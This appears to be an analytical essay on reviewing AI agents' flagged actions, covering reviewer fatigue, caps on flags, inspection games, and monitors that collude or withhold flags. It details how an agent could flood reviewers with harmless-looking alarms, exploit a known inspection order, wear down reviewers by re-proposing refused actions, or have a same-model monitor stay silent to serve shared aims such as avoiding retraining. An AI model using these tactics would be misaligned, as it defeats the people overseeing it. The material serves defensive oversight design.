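Huang and Zhu propose a milder form of hiding as a defence. After the operator opens an alert, software shows up to three of the next alerts without a sound or in a paler colour. It learns by trial and error how many to show this way, depending on the label of the opened alert. The operator can still switch to one of these less noticeable alerts, and skipped alerts are queued for later. In a simulated control room, this cut the expected loss by 20% for critical-looking alerts from physical equipment and by about 16% for the other three kinds. The simulation used assumed costs, such as $300 for every alert left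 unopened or unfinished, and involved no human operators.

The simulation also showed what Huang and Zhu call the attacker's dilemma. More frequent attacks do more damage, but each one adds to the attacker's costs, and attacking too often would exceed the attacker's budget. They describe the cost as rising exponentially with frequency, although their budget formula makes it proportional.

The dilemma weakens when feints require few resources. If a feint requires half the resources of a real attack, an attacker with fixed resources does the most damage by sending roughly equal numbers of each. If it requires a tenth, the damage keeps rising with the share of feints, and once feints make up more than 80% of the attacks, the defence no longer reduces the damage.

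An AI agent needs only seconds to write a harmless command that looks alarming, and the company that runs the agent pays for the computing. Money is therefore unlikely to deter the agent from flooding reviewers with false alarms, so any deterrent has to come from the risk that somebody notices.

### When escalating fewer actions is safer

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan, examines how many actions a monitor should escalate, or send to a human reviewer, if the reviewer gets tired. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard. They included dangerous commands in disguise, harmless commands that look frightening, and ambiguous actions such as installing a package. Turan judged 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. A monitor then gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules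 for the clear cases and an AI model for the rest. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the others go to the reviewer.

If the reviewer were perfect, the best policy for these actions would be to escalate almost all of them. This is because Turan treats letting through an action that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation, and the monitor can't catch every dangerous action without also escalating nearly every safe one.

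The best policy changes once the reviewer can tire. Let *ℓ* be the number of actions the reviewer has already handled and *C* the number they can handle before fatigue begins. The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to *C* actions, loses two percentage points of reliability with each further action, and never falls below 20%. Turan ran the simulation with different thresholds for the monitor. The dangerous actions that get through include those the monitor never escalated and those the tired reviewer approved.

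| Reviewer's capacity *C* | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's reliability falls to its minimum after 65 actions. If the monitor escalates all 125, nearly half the reviews happen at that minimum. If it escalates only 64% of them, some dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer is fresher for the rest, and the share of dangerous actions that get through drops from 57% to 42%.

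Turan then simulated a flood in which one malicious action follows a run of harmless filler actions. Under a strict policy, the monitor escalates 88% of the filler. Fifty filler actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval, and longer runs raise that to about 80%. Under a load-aware policy, which adjusts the threshold to how much the reviewer can handle, the monitor escalates only 26% of the filler. The malicious action has no chance of approval until the run reaches about 100 actions. At 110 its chance is 10%, and by 250 it is the same as under the strict policy. The load-aware threshold therefore delays the attack, but somebody still has to notice the flood and stop it before the reviewer tires.

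The 0% figure also leaves out a drawback of the higher threshold, which would let some dangerous actions run without human review, as it does in the main experiment. The figure implies that the simulation always sends the malicious action to the reviewer. Load-aware escalation works to the extent that the monitor can score filler actions lower than harmful ones. If it can't, raising the threshold removes both from the queue.

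These results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured, and Turan acknowledges that the benefit of escalating less follows directly from it. Real reviewers, like Anthropic's testers, start with a much lower catch rate than the curve assumes. The testers' catch rate fell by about 70% over a long session, close to the 80% fall in Turan's curve, so the general pattern may be more reliable than the exact percentages. Two-thirds of the actions in the set also count as dangerous, unlike in a working queue. The finding that 64% is the safest share to escalate is therefore little guide to the safest share at a company where one action in 10,000 is harmful.

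Turan also had a model judge the risk of the actions as three reviewer personas with different styles. The personas agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic one called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The majority verdict of the three matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time. Because the reviewers were all AI personas, the experiment does not show how much people would disagree.

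### Login requests at Uber and bug reports at curl

People have also overloaded reviewers, sometimes on purpose. In September 2022 an attacker had an Uber contractor's password, probably bought from criminals who had infected the contractor's personal device. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve it. The contractor didn't approve the first requests, which kept the attacker out, but eventually accepted one. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and gained wider access to internal tools such as Slack. InfoQ (2022) reports that the attacker also posed as Uber's IT staff, which Uber's update doesn't mention, so persuasion may have contributed as much as repetition.

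Every request in the Uber attack was harmful, so the attacker wasn't hiding one among harmless requests. The attack worked because the attacker could ask again after each refusal. If a person had a 2% chance of accepting each request, and each decision were independent, there would be a 64% chance that they accepted at least one of fifty requests. An agent that keeps proposing an action after a reviewer has refused it has the same advantage, whether or not it intends to wear the reviewer down. A system can remove that advantage by making a refusal final until somebody reopens the question, and by treating repeated attempts as a reason to investigate.

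The curl project, which maintains an open-source tool for transferring data, paid rewards to people who reported security vulnerabilities. During 2025 its maintainers began receiving large numbers of reports written with AI, some of which described functions and crashes that did not exist. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) reports that seven arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026. Some of the seven described genuine bugs but none described a vulnerability, and the maintainers had to check them all to find that out. The senders were apparently trying to earn the reward, not to use up the maintainers' time.

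The curl project stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports on 1 February, which removed the incentive to send careless ones but did not reduce the reviewers' workload. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk reports were no longer a problem by April. He put the share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as before AI-written reports became common. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Better AI tools may explain the improvement in quality as much as the end of the rewards does.

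Good reports were exhausting too. In May, Stenberg wrote that more than one report was arriving a day, that he was working longer hours than ever before, and that his wife was concerned about his hours (quoted in Willison, *The pressure*, 2026). According to the slides for his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. By late October the project was receiving about ten reports a day, which would take 20 hours of work even at only two hours each.

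Some people advised curl's maintainers to ignore anything written with AI. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, replied that the reports are typically accurate, and that leaving a real vulnerability unfixed because an AI found it would endanger users. A reviewer of agents' actions faces a weaker form of this problem. In the worked example, fewer than one in a hundred flags is real, but nobody can tell which ones are real without opening them.

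According to Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), a software vendor's blog post from early July, the curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports on 1 July and planned to resume on 3 August. The pause gave a small team a rest, but it also blocked reports of real vulnerabilities. A company that switched off its monitor for five weeks would take a larger risk, because its agents would keep acting.

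curl's experience also shows that accuracy alone does not protect a review team. If a company deployed a much better monitor and ten times as many agents, it could have few false alarms and still raise more real flags than people could investigate.

### A limit on each agent's flags

curl has since tried to limit how much any one person can send. In his newsletter, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, says that a contributor may now have only two proposed code changes open at a time, whether or not they used AI. Naito reports that arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, similarly began limiting each person to two submissions a month in 2026.

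A company could limit how many flags each agent can add to the queue to, say, 40 a day. In the worked example, fifty agents raise about 20 flags each on a normal day, and here one of them causes the 1,000 extra false alarms. With the cap, only 40 of that agent's 1,020 flags enter the queue, which holds about 1,029 in total. Reviewers then have a 19% chance of opening a real flag from any other agent, almost as high as before the flood.

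The cap makes reviewers less likely to see the flooding agent's own harmful action, because the agent's false alarms use up its allowance. If the company admits 40 of the agent's 1,020 flags at random, a flag on a harmful action has a 4% chance of entering the queue and then a 19% chance of being opened. Its overall chance of being opened is less than 1%, compared with about 10% without a cap.

Exceeding the cap must therefore suspend the agent. Its pending actions stop, it starts no new ones, and a person investigates the agent as a single case. At six minutes each, reading the 40 flags that led to the suspension would take four hours, a fifth of that day's review budget, but it ensures that someone reads every flag, including any real ones. The agent may already have done damage before the suspension, but it can't do more while the investigation continues.

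Suspending the agent also deals with a weakness that Naito identifies in caps on review. A cap on reviewers' hours protects the reviewers, but the backlog still grows without limit if cases arrive faster than they can finish them. Suspension reduces the number of new cases.

A cap on flags works only if each flag can be reliably traced to its sender. LWN, a news site that covers open-source software, reports that curl tried banning people who sent AI-written reports. Such a ban does little good if a banned person can open a new account the next day. A company can identify its agents more easily because it issues their accounts. If an agent starts helper agents, the company should count their flags towards that agent's own cap, since otherwise the agent could exceed its limit by delegating.

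The harder problem is suspending agents that have done nothing wrong, because flags come in bursts. An agent that has to delete several hundred temporary files may set off the same rule each time, and a cap would stop it in the middle of a legitimate job. If flags came independently at an average of 20 a day, one of the fifty agents would exceed 40 only about once every two years. If wrongful suspensions happen every week instead, managers will develop alarm fatigue in place of the reviewers and start lifting suspensions without looking into them. Grouping near-identical flags into one case before counting them would avoid many of these suspensions, but whoever reviews the group would need to check that every action in it really is the same.

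### Why a flood exposes its source

A flood large enough to matter is easy to notice. In the worked example without a cap, the flooding agent would account for just over half of all flags and about 100 of the 200 cases reviewers opened that day. Reviewers could see the problem without opening a case, because a count of flags per agent would show one agent at 1,020 and the others near 20. At Uber, too, every login request was a sign that somebody else had the contractor's password.

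A flood small enough to be inconspicuous would be almost useless. An agent that doubled its own flags, from 20 to 40, would stay within the cap but lower a real flag's chance of being opened only from 19.8% to 19.4%. With a cap and suspension in place, a flooding agent therefore does face a version of the attacker's dilemma, in which flooding risks exposure instead of costing money. The dilemma is worst for a model that would lose everything if caught once, because flooding is about the most visible way to manipulate review.

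A sudden burst of flags can attract attention without raising suspicion, though. Most bursts probably have innocent causes, such as a faulty tool or a badly written monitoring rule, and a team that has traced ten of them to software faults may not investigate the eleventh carefully. An investigator who reads only the false alarms will find that each flagged action was harmless and may conclude that the monitor is to blame. The investigator also needs to check the agent's other actions from the same period, including those that nobody flagged.

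Counting flags per agent is less useful if the increase comes from the whole fleet. After a model update, for example, each of the fifty agents might raise 20 more flags a day. That would also add 1,000 flags, but no agent would exceed its cap or stand out from the others. The company could still notice the rise in the total and roll back the update while it investigated. Until the rollback, the outcome would depend on which 200 of the 2,009 flags the reviewers chose to open.

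## Choosing which flags to inspect when the agent may adapt

The reviewers in the worked example choose their 200 flags at random. Many organisations would rather open the most serious-looking flags first. That makes sense if harmful actions are accidents, but less sense if an agent runs on an untrusted model that has learned the order, because the model can then favour harmful actions whose flags look too minor for reviewers to reach.

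Game theorists call this an inspection game. An inspector who cannot check everything chooses a rule for what to check, and a possible violator reacts to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes the inspector as a leader who announces a strategy and commits to it. According to the paper, work on these games began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to auditing and environmental surveillance.

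The inspector's rule usually involves chance, so a violator may know that a hospital checks one record in ten but not which ones it will check today. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that audits how its employees use patient records. It assumes that the employees know the audit rule, either from watching it in use or because the hospital has published it. This follows the computer security principle that a safeguard should work even if everybody knows how it operates.

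### When a violation stops paying

Suppose a violation gains *G* for the violator if nobody catches it and costs *L* if somebody does, while behaving properly gains nothing. If *p* is the chance of being caught, then:

expected gain = (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

The expected gain from a violation is positive until *p* reaches *G*/(*G* + *L*), and above that the violator does better to behave. In *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections likewise deter a violation if the violator can expect less from it than from behaving legally.

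If the loss equals the gain, inspectors have to catch half of all violations. If the loss is 99 times the gain, catching 1% is enough, so a heavy penalty can make up for a shortage of inspections. However, in the model by Blocki and colleagues, where the hospital chooses both what to inspect and how severely to punish, harsher punishment lowers the hospital's utility because it can create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity.

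*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies people who misreport their circumstances to obtain a benefit, and states the condition slightly differently. In its model, a cheat keeps the benefit but, if caught, pays a penalty that may include returning it. One example is Virginia, where a driver caught evading a toll must pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With a $5 toll and the full fee, evasion no longer saves money on average once the chance of being caught reaches 5/105, or about 4.8%.

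Refusing approval removes the violator's gain, but a later audit may not. If the violator keeps the gain, a penalty smaller than the gain cannot deter the violation, even if inspectors catch every violation.

At exactly the threshold, the violator has no reason to prefer either course. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent violators do whatever is worst for the auditor, so a cautious inspector would aim slightly above the threshold.

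### A hundred inspections for a thousand flags

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 flags a day and can inspect 100. Of the 1,000, 900 are type A, such as changes to ordinary files, and 100 are type B, such as changes to who can open a customer database. An unnoticed violation is worth 1 unit to the violator if it is type A and 5 units if it is type B. For now, we assume that every violation raises a flag and that inspecting the flag always reveals the violation.

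Under strict priority, reviewers inspect every type B flag, so type B violations always fail. This leaves no time to inspect type A flags, so type A violations always succeed. Increasing the penalty doesn't deter them, because they are never caught.

The organisation can avoid leaving such an opening by choosing inspection rates that make both violations equally profitable. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of type A and type B flags that reviewers inspect. With no penalty, the rates must satisfy 1 − *a* = 5(1 − *b*), and the budget requires 900*a* + 100*b* = 100. The solution is to inspect roughly 20 type A flags (2.2%) and 80 type B flags (80.4%).

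The table shows what a violator can expect from the more profitable of the two violations. A negative figure means that neither pays.

| How reviewers use 100 inspections | Type A inspected | Type B inspected | Best expected gain, no penalty | Best expected gain, penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 10% | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Type B first | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Equal gains, assuming no penalty | 2.2% | 80.4% | 0.98 | −0.1 |
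| Equal gains, assuming a penalty of 50 | 9.3% | 15.9% | 4.2 | −3.8 |

Without a penalty, equalising the gains barely improves on strict priority. The violator's expected gain falls from 1 to 0.98, because 20 inspections spread over 900 flags rarely find anything. With a penalty of 50, the same rates deter both violations. The inspection rates needed for deterrence are then 1/51, or about 2%, for type A and 5/55, or about 9%, for type B. If allocated well, 27 inspections a day would be enough to meet both, and 100 could deter both types with any penalty above about 12.

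The two equalising rules divide the inspections very differently. If the organisation counts on a penalty of 50, it does best to spend 84 inspections on type A and 16 on type B. But if the violator doesn't mind the penalty, a type B violation has an expected gain of 4.2. An organisation that doesn't know whether its penalties matter to the violator is safer with the rates in the third row, which keep the violator's expected gain to at most 0.98.

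Inspections also have to last the whole day. In a talk summarised by MS2Discovery, a research institute at Wilfrid Laurier University, the game theorist Bernhard von Stengel analysed a game where an inspector spreads a few inspections over many periods. By committing to a strategy, the inspector can induce legal behaviour as long as inspections remain. Reviewers who predictably use up their inspections by mid-afternoon would lose that advantage for the rest of the day, so they should either save some for later or sample from the full day's flags.

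### When reviewers miss what they inspect

A reviewer can open the right flag and still approve the action. The chance of being caught is therefore the inspection rate multiplied by the catch rate, which is the share of inspected violations that reviewers catch. Halving the catch rate doubles the number of inspections needed. With a penalty of 50, deterring both violations takes 27 inspections if reviewers catch every violation they inspect and about 54 if they catch half. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it takes about 197, nearly twice the budget.

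If reviewers miss too many of the violations they inspect, they can't deter the agent however many flags they open. After fifty or more prompts, Anthropic's testers stopped about 5% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the agent would still gain from a type B violation even if reviewers opened every type B flag, because deterring it requires a 9% chance of being caught.

Inspection rates close to the threshold are fragile for the same reason. The policy in the third row of the table inspects 2.2% of type A flags when 2% would be just enough, so it stops deterring type A violations once the catch rate falls below about 90%. Moving 20 inspections from type B to type A would deter both types of violation down to a catch rate of about 44%, but a violator who ignored penalties could then expect to gain 2 instead of 0.98.

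Catch rates can also differ between types of flag. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for auditors who lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets. If only one reviewer understands database permissions, the others' inspections of type B flags may deter very little. The organisation should therefore count only inspections by competent reviewers.

The monitor matters too, because this kind of inspection misses any violation that raises no flag. In the first worked example, reviewers open only about 18% of harmful actions. If they recognised all of these as harmful, a penalty of 4.6 times the gain would deter the agent. With the testers' 13.6% catch rate, the chance of being caught drops to 2.4%, and the penalty has to be about 40 times the gain.

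### Alert policies that expect an attacker

Security software often ranks alerts by severity. Suricata, an open-source program that detects network intrusions, gives each rule a fixed priority. This kind of ranking has the same weakness as strict priority in the example, and researchers have looked for policies that are harder to exploit.

*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem using data from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff access electronic medical records about 1.8 million times on a working day, triggering more than 30,000 alerts. The proposed policy limits how much of the inspection budget each alert type can use and randomly chooses the order in which to inspect the types from a small set of possible orders. A potential attacker knows the limits and the probability of each order, but has to act before knowing which order was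 chosen.

In a small synthetic test, four alert types produced 19 false alarms on average, and the auditor could make ten inspections. The best policy allowed at most three inspections of any type. It put the type most rewarding for attackers first about 53% of the time, and the least rewarding type first the other 47%. Strict priority would always have put the least rewarding type last.

Yan and colleagues then used 28 working days of hospital records and seven alert types, which covered cases such as an employee opening the record of somebody with the same surname or address. Once the budget reached 90 inspections, less than a quarter of the average number of these alerts, no simulated employee had anything to gain from an attack. They note that even this coverage would be high in reality. Prioritizing the most damaging alert types performed very poorly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that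 the gains and penalties were ad hoc, so the result is better evidence for the general approach than for any particular budget.

The method assumes that the auditor can learn from old logs how many false alarms of each type to expect. Yan and colleagues put the chance that attackers manipulate those numbers at almost zero, since the effort would outweigh the gain from a few undetected attacks. That is reasonable for a hospital employee, but less so for an AI agent, which can flood the queue with false alarms with little effort. If 900 extra type B flags arrived in the two-type example, 80 inspections would cover 8% of type B flags instead of 80%.

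An auditor could wait to see the day's flags before setting the inspection rates. Das and colleagues prove that waiting has no advantage in their model, but the proof assumes that no single person's report changes the overall counts. One agent among fifty can change them a great deal, so an organisation that reviews agents probably needs to adjust its rates to each day's flags.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) does let the inspection policy respond to the current alert counts. The attacker knows the policy, the uninspected alerts and all earlier inspections, and is unaware only of the outcome of the current random draw. The method starts with a few simple policies for the defender and the attacker and works out the best mix for each. For each side in turn, it then trains a neural network to find the best reply to the opponent's mix, adds that reply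 to the available policies and repeats the process. In the experiments, this converged in fewer than 15 rounds.

With alerts from Suricata, the learned policy did about 50% better than dividing inspections evenly among alert types, which in turn did much better than following Suricata's own priorities. In a credit-card fraud test, the learned policy typically beat the alternatives by at least 25%. Two earlier game-theoretic methods sometimes did worse than an even split because they planned for one period at a time while the attacker adapted over several. But one of them beat the learned policy by 8% to 13% when the attacker simply went for the most valuable targets. *SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022) later reported up to 30% lower losses with a different learning algorithm.

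Tong and colleagues also assume that false alarms follow a known distribution, which the defender can estimate from past logs. Their attackers face a limit on effort but no penalty for being caught, so the experiments measure how well the policies stop attacks, not whether they deter attackers.

The intrusion results depend partly on how many alerts each attack set off. A password-guessing attack set off 1,230 alerts of a type that normally produced about 7,200 false alarms per half-hour. The model counts an attack as detected if the defender inspects any one of its alerts, so ten random inspections of that type would have about a 79% chance of catching it. A web attack in the same data set off only six alerts, among about 1,600 false alarms, and catching it half the time would take about 175 random inspections. A single harmful command from an AI agent may raise just one flag, which would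 make it harder to find than either attack.

### An adversarial test of an alert queue

Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) attacked an alert-inspection system developed with the US Army Research Lab in *Two Can Play That Game*. The system decides when to call in extra analysts to keep the queue from growing too long, not which alerts to inspect. In the simulation, about 1,919 alerts arrived each hour and the regular analysts could inspect at most 1,920. The system could add up to 28,800 inspections over two weeks. Its designers had trained it against random surges, but Shah and colleagues trained an attacker to add alerts at the worst possible times.

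When the attacker could add no more alerts than the defender had extra inspections, the average wait stayed below three hours in all 500 simulated runs. When the attacker could add 10% more alerts than the defender had extra inspections, the wait exceeded the centre's four-hour limit 22% of the time. Shah and colleagues also proved that some policy can withstand any attacker with no more resources than the defender, and that an attacker with sufficiently more resources can overwhelm every policy.

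The attacker also succeeded with a smaller budget once Shah and colleagues dropped an assumption made in training. The system called in analysts in blocks of 60 inspections, and its designers had assumed that extra alerts would also arrive in blocks of 60. When the attacker sent smaller blocks, the system called in more inspections than the alerts required and exhausted its reserve, and the wait exceeded four hours 12% of the time. After retraining against this attacker, the defender kept the wait under two hours 95% of the time, and the researchers found no further successful attack.

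The defence thus withstood the strongest attacker its designers allowed for but failed against one they had ruled out. The resource condition also gives a company that runs AI agents a reason to limit how many flags each agent can raise, because an agent with no limit could always raise more than the reviewers could inspect. In the simulation, a simple rule that called in enough extra inspections to clear any backlog above a set level did somewhat worse than the learned policy. Shah and colleagues still consider the rule a competitive option for deployment because people can understand it.

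### What a model could lose

A company that applied the deterrence condition to an AI agent would need values for *G* and *L*. It can't fine a model, but it can refuse an action, stop the agent, retrain the model or withdraw it. Whether any of these counts as a loss depends on what the model is trying to achieve.

Suppose a model cares only about finishing its current task and can finish it only by breaking a rule. It gets nothing if it behaves properly and nothing if it is stopped, so *L* is zero, *G*/(*G* + *L*) is 1, and only certain detection would deter the violation. Deterrence is easier if the model can also finish the task properly, but more slowly. If finishing is worth 10 to it and the shortcut is worth an extra 1, it loses the 10 it would have had anyway if it is caught, and about a 9% chance of being caught is enough to deter it.

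A model whose aims outlast the task has more to lose, because retraining might remove those aims and withdrawing the model would end every plan that depends on it. But stopping one agent may do little to hinder those aims if other copies continue to pursue them.

*G* is no easier to estimate. A company can judge how much harm an action would do, but an action that does little harm could still be valuable to a model with an unintended aim. Yan et al. and Tong et al. treat the attacker's gain as equal to the defender's loss, which simplifies the mathematics but may be badly wrong for a model whose aims nobody knows.

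### Whether a model would respond

Deterrence in the ordinary sense requires the model to anticipate an inspection and change its behaviour to avoid the consequences. The alert experiments did not test this, since they used simulated attackers instead of AI agents doing ordinary work. A direct test would vary the inspection rate and the penalty separately and count violations.

The simulations suggest that software can learn to exploit an inspection policy. The attackers simulated by Tong and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues learned by trial and error over many rounds, earning rewards for successful attacks. A coding agent has had no such practice unless its training happened to reward violations that nobody noticed.

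Training could do that by accident. Suppose that during training an agent receives a reward of *G* for an unnoticed violation and a penalty of *L* for a caught one. Its average reward is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, the same expression as before. If behaving properly earns no reward, training should strengthen any kind of violation that reviewers catch at a rate below *G*/(*G* + *L*) and weaken any kind that they catch at a higher rate. This can happen without any foresight by the model. A developer who reviewed training runs by strict priority could end up rewarding type A violations.

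If the model is not strategic and its harmful actions are accidents, strict priority prevents more harm. Suppose that 1% of flags of each type are real, and that each violation harms the organisation as much as it would benefit a violator. The day's flags then include nine type A accidents that each do 1 unit of harm and one type B accident that does 5. Strict priority prevents 5 units of harm, while the rates in the third row of the table prevent about 4.2. Guarding against a strategic model therefore prevents about 16% less harm in this case, which seems a reasonable trade-off when nobody knows whether the model is strategic.

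### What a model can learn about the rule

A model could learn an inspection rule from its training data. OpenAI, for example, has published that it re-examines a random 5% of unflagged activity, and later models may be trained on descriptions like this. An agent may also have records of which of its actions people held up. Learning a low rate from experience is harder, particularly for an agent that starts each job with no memory of the last one. At the 2.2% rate for type A, for example, reviewers would inspect only about one flagged action in 46.

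Keeping the inspection rates secret has limited value. Tong and colleagues design their policy for an attacker who knows it, and note that an attacker with less information can only do worse. Secrecy may even weaken deterrence, because inspections can't deter a model that has no information about them. The organisation can publish the rates as long as it keeps the random draw secret.

The announcement can deter the model only if the model treats it as true, and a model that has met invented scenarios in tests may not. The organisation also has to follow the policy it announced. Inspections of type A flags are tedious and nearly always find nothing, so reviewers who fall behind will be tempted to skip them. If they do, the organisation returns to strict priority, contrary to its published policy.

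### When one catch affects every copy

Catching one copy of a model misbehaving may matter much more than catching one dishonest employee. The company learns something about all the copies and can withdraw them together, whereas an employer who dismisses a dishonest employee still has to watch the others.

Suppose fifty agents run on the same model and each attempts one type A violation. If reviewers inspect 2.2% of type A flags and recognise every violation they open, they have about a 67% chance of catching at least one. If one catch led the company to withdraw the model and undo every agent's gain, a penalty worth half of the fifty gains combined would deter the plan. A single violator facing the same inspection rate would have to lose 45 times its gain to be deterred.

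This calculation assumes that the inspections succeed or fail independently. With the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the chance of catching at least one violation falls to about 14%. It could be lower still if all fifty violations look alike, because reviewers who misunderstand one may misunderstand the rest.

The threat of withdrawal also has to be credible. Blocki and colleagues assume that the auditor loses something by punishing, and withdrawing a model would interrupt all the work its agents do, so managers might prefer to treat a single case as a fault and repair it. A model that expects its developer to replace it soon also has less to lose, so the same inspection rate may deter it less.

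Withdrawing a model for every violation would weaken deterrence in another way. A model that had already committed a small violation, and expected to be withdrawn if anyone found it, would have less reason to avoid a large one. A model might also have a reason to hide honest mistakes. The company could withdraw models only for deliberate violations, but it would then have to distinguish those from mistakes.

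## Monitors that withhold flags

Reviewers eventually discover a false alarm when they open the case and find nothing wrong. If a monitor withholds a flag, they have no case to open, so the agent's action goes ahead and their workload falls slightly.

In the two-stage version of the worked example, a second model reads the first monitor's flags and passes about 108 cases a day to human reviewers, roughly eight of them real. If it began to dismiss every real flag, the queue would shrink to about 100 cases. The total could easily vary by ten from day to day, so the change would not stand out. A manager who counted the harmful actions reviewers stopped would see that number drop to zero. But if the model had dismissed real flags from the start, the manager would have no earlier count for comparison, and a queue of only false alarms would make it look as if the agents were safe and the monitor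 too sensitive.

The people who tune the monitor also hear far more about false alarms than about missed harms. Complaints about false alarms arrive within hours, but people learn of a missed harm only if somebody notices the damage. Tuning therefore tends to reduce the number of flags, even when every model involved is honest.

### A supervisor with a reason to stay silent

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) introduced economists' standard model of this problem. A principal, such as a factory owner, employs an agent to do the work and a supervisor to report on it. For AI, the company is the principal and the monitor is the supervisor.

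In the model in Mookherjee's *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009), working conditions are either good or bad, and the agent learns which before deciding how hard to work. The principal sees only the output, so an agent in good conditions can work less and pretend that conditions were bad. To prevent this, the principal has to pay extra for high output. A supervisor can reduce that extra pay by sometimes finding proof of what the conditions were. The supervisor can suppress this proof but cannot fabricate it.

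The agent loses the extra pay if the supervisor reports proof of good conditions, so the agent will offer the supervisor part of that pay to stay silent. A supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by accepting. The principal cannot easily detect the lie, because a supervisor who reports finding nothing is often telling the truth.

Let *S* be what a report would cost the agent, and *k* the fraction of a bribe's value that reaches the supervisor. The agent will pay at most *S*, which is worth *kS* to the supervisor. If the principal pays a reward *r* for reporting, honesty is at least as good for the supervisor as silence when:

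*r* ≥ *kS*

If the agent would lose 100 from a report and only 40% of a bribe's value gets through, a reward of 40 for reporting is enough. In Tirole's 1986 model, bribes lose no value, so *k* is 1 and the reward has to match the agent's whole stake. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) attributes the version in which bribes lose value to his 1992 model.

The principal can raise the supervisor's reward, make bribes harder to pass on, or cut the agent's extra pay so that the agent has less to protect. According to Mookherjee, the best contract in Tirole's model rewards the supervisor and weakens the agent's incentives. With weaker incentives, the agent works less. The reward makes the supervisor's income depend on the luck of finding proof, so a supervisor who dislikes risk wants higher average pay.

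Bribes can be favours rather than money. In the 1985 working paper that preceded the article, Tirole describes foremen who cover for their workers in return for a quieter workshop, and defence contractors who hire officials they have dealt with. Such favours depend on an understanding that builds up over time, so he argues that organisations may want to keep these relationships short, or use outside consultants, who see less of what goes on but have little opportunity to exchange favours.

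Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) show that rewards meant to stop supervisors from taking bribes give them a reason to extort money instead, for example by threatening to report something that did not happen. An AI monitor is unlikely to extort anything, but one whose training rewarded every flag would learn to raise false alarms. The reward has to depend on whether the flag was correct, so somebody has to check. Khalil and colleagues conclude that efforts to fight corruption should be based on making information verifiable. A monitor can make a flag verifiable by citing the command and the file that the command changed. A decision to clear an action is harder to verify, because the monitor can at most list what it examined.

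### When the monitor is a copy of the agent

In Tirole's model the agent has to pay for silence because the supervisor gains nothing from the agent's success. That may not be true of a monitor and an agent that run on the same model. Let *V* be what the monitor itself gains if the harmful action goes ahead. Honest reporting then requires:

*r* ≥ *kS* + *V*

If the two copies share all their aims, the monitor has as much at stake as the agent, so *V* equals *S* and the agent doesn't need to bribe it. The reward must then be at least *S*, the same minimum as in Tirole's model without losses. Blocking every channel between the copies would reduce *k* to zero but leave *V* unchanged. Mookherjee notes that when bribery costs nothing, the supervisor and the agent behave as if they were a single player. Two copies with the same aims might behave this way without making a deal.

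They might not need to exchange messages either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes simulated markets in which agents running on DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in text before it answers, set prices for competing firms. The agents tended to collude tacitly, keeping prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, even when instructed not to. Pricing agents meet repeatedly and can react to each other's prices, whereas a monitor may judge each case once and remember nothing afterwards. The experiment is therefore evidence that similar models can coordinate without an agreement, but only weak evidence that a monitor would cover for an agent.

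Whether a monitor is likely to collude with a copy of itself depends on whether the two share aims. They have the same weights, the numbers set by training, so an aim that training put there should be present in both. But the monitor has different instructions, and it may aim only to do its own task of finding misbehaviour. A model that cares only about finishing its current task gains nothing when another copy finishes a different one. The risk is greater with aims that outlast a task, such as avoiding retraining, because any copy's success would then serve them. In laboratory studies, researchers have deliberately produced monitors that do not flag misbehaviour by a copy of themselves (for example, Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026, *Model Organisms of Collusion*).

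### Collusion, correlated error and not looking

A monitor with no unintended aims can also clear harmful actions through correlated error, which happens when it has the same blind spots as the agent. If neither knows that a certain command deletes backups, the agent may run the command by mistake and the monitor may see nothing wrong with it.

Similar mistakes undermine the value of a second opinion. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. In general, if each misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

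*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of cases get past both, so adding the second monitor removes less than half of the first one's misses, compared with nine-tenths if the misses were independent. If the correlation is 1, adding the second monitor removes none of them.

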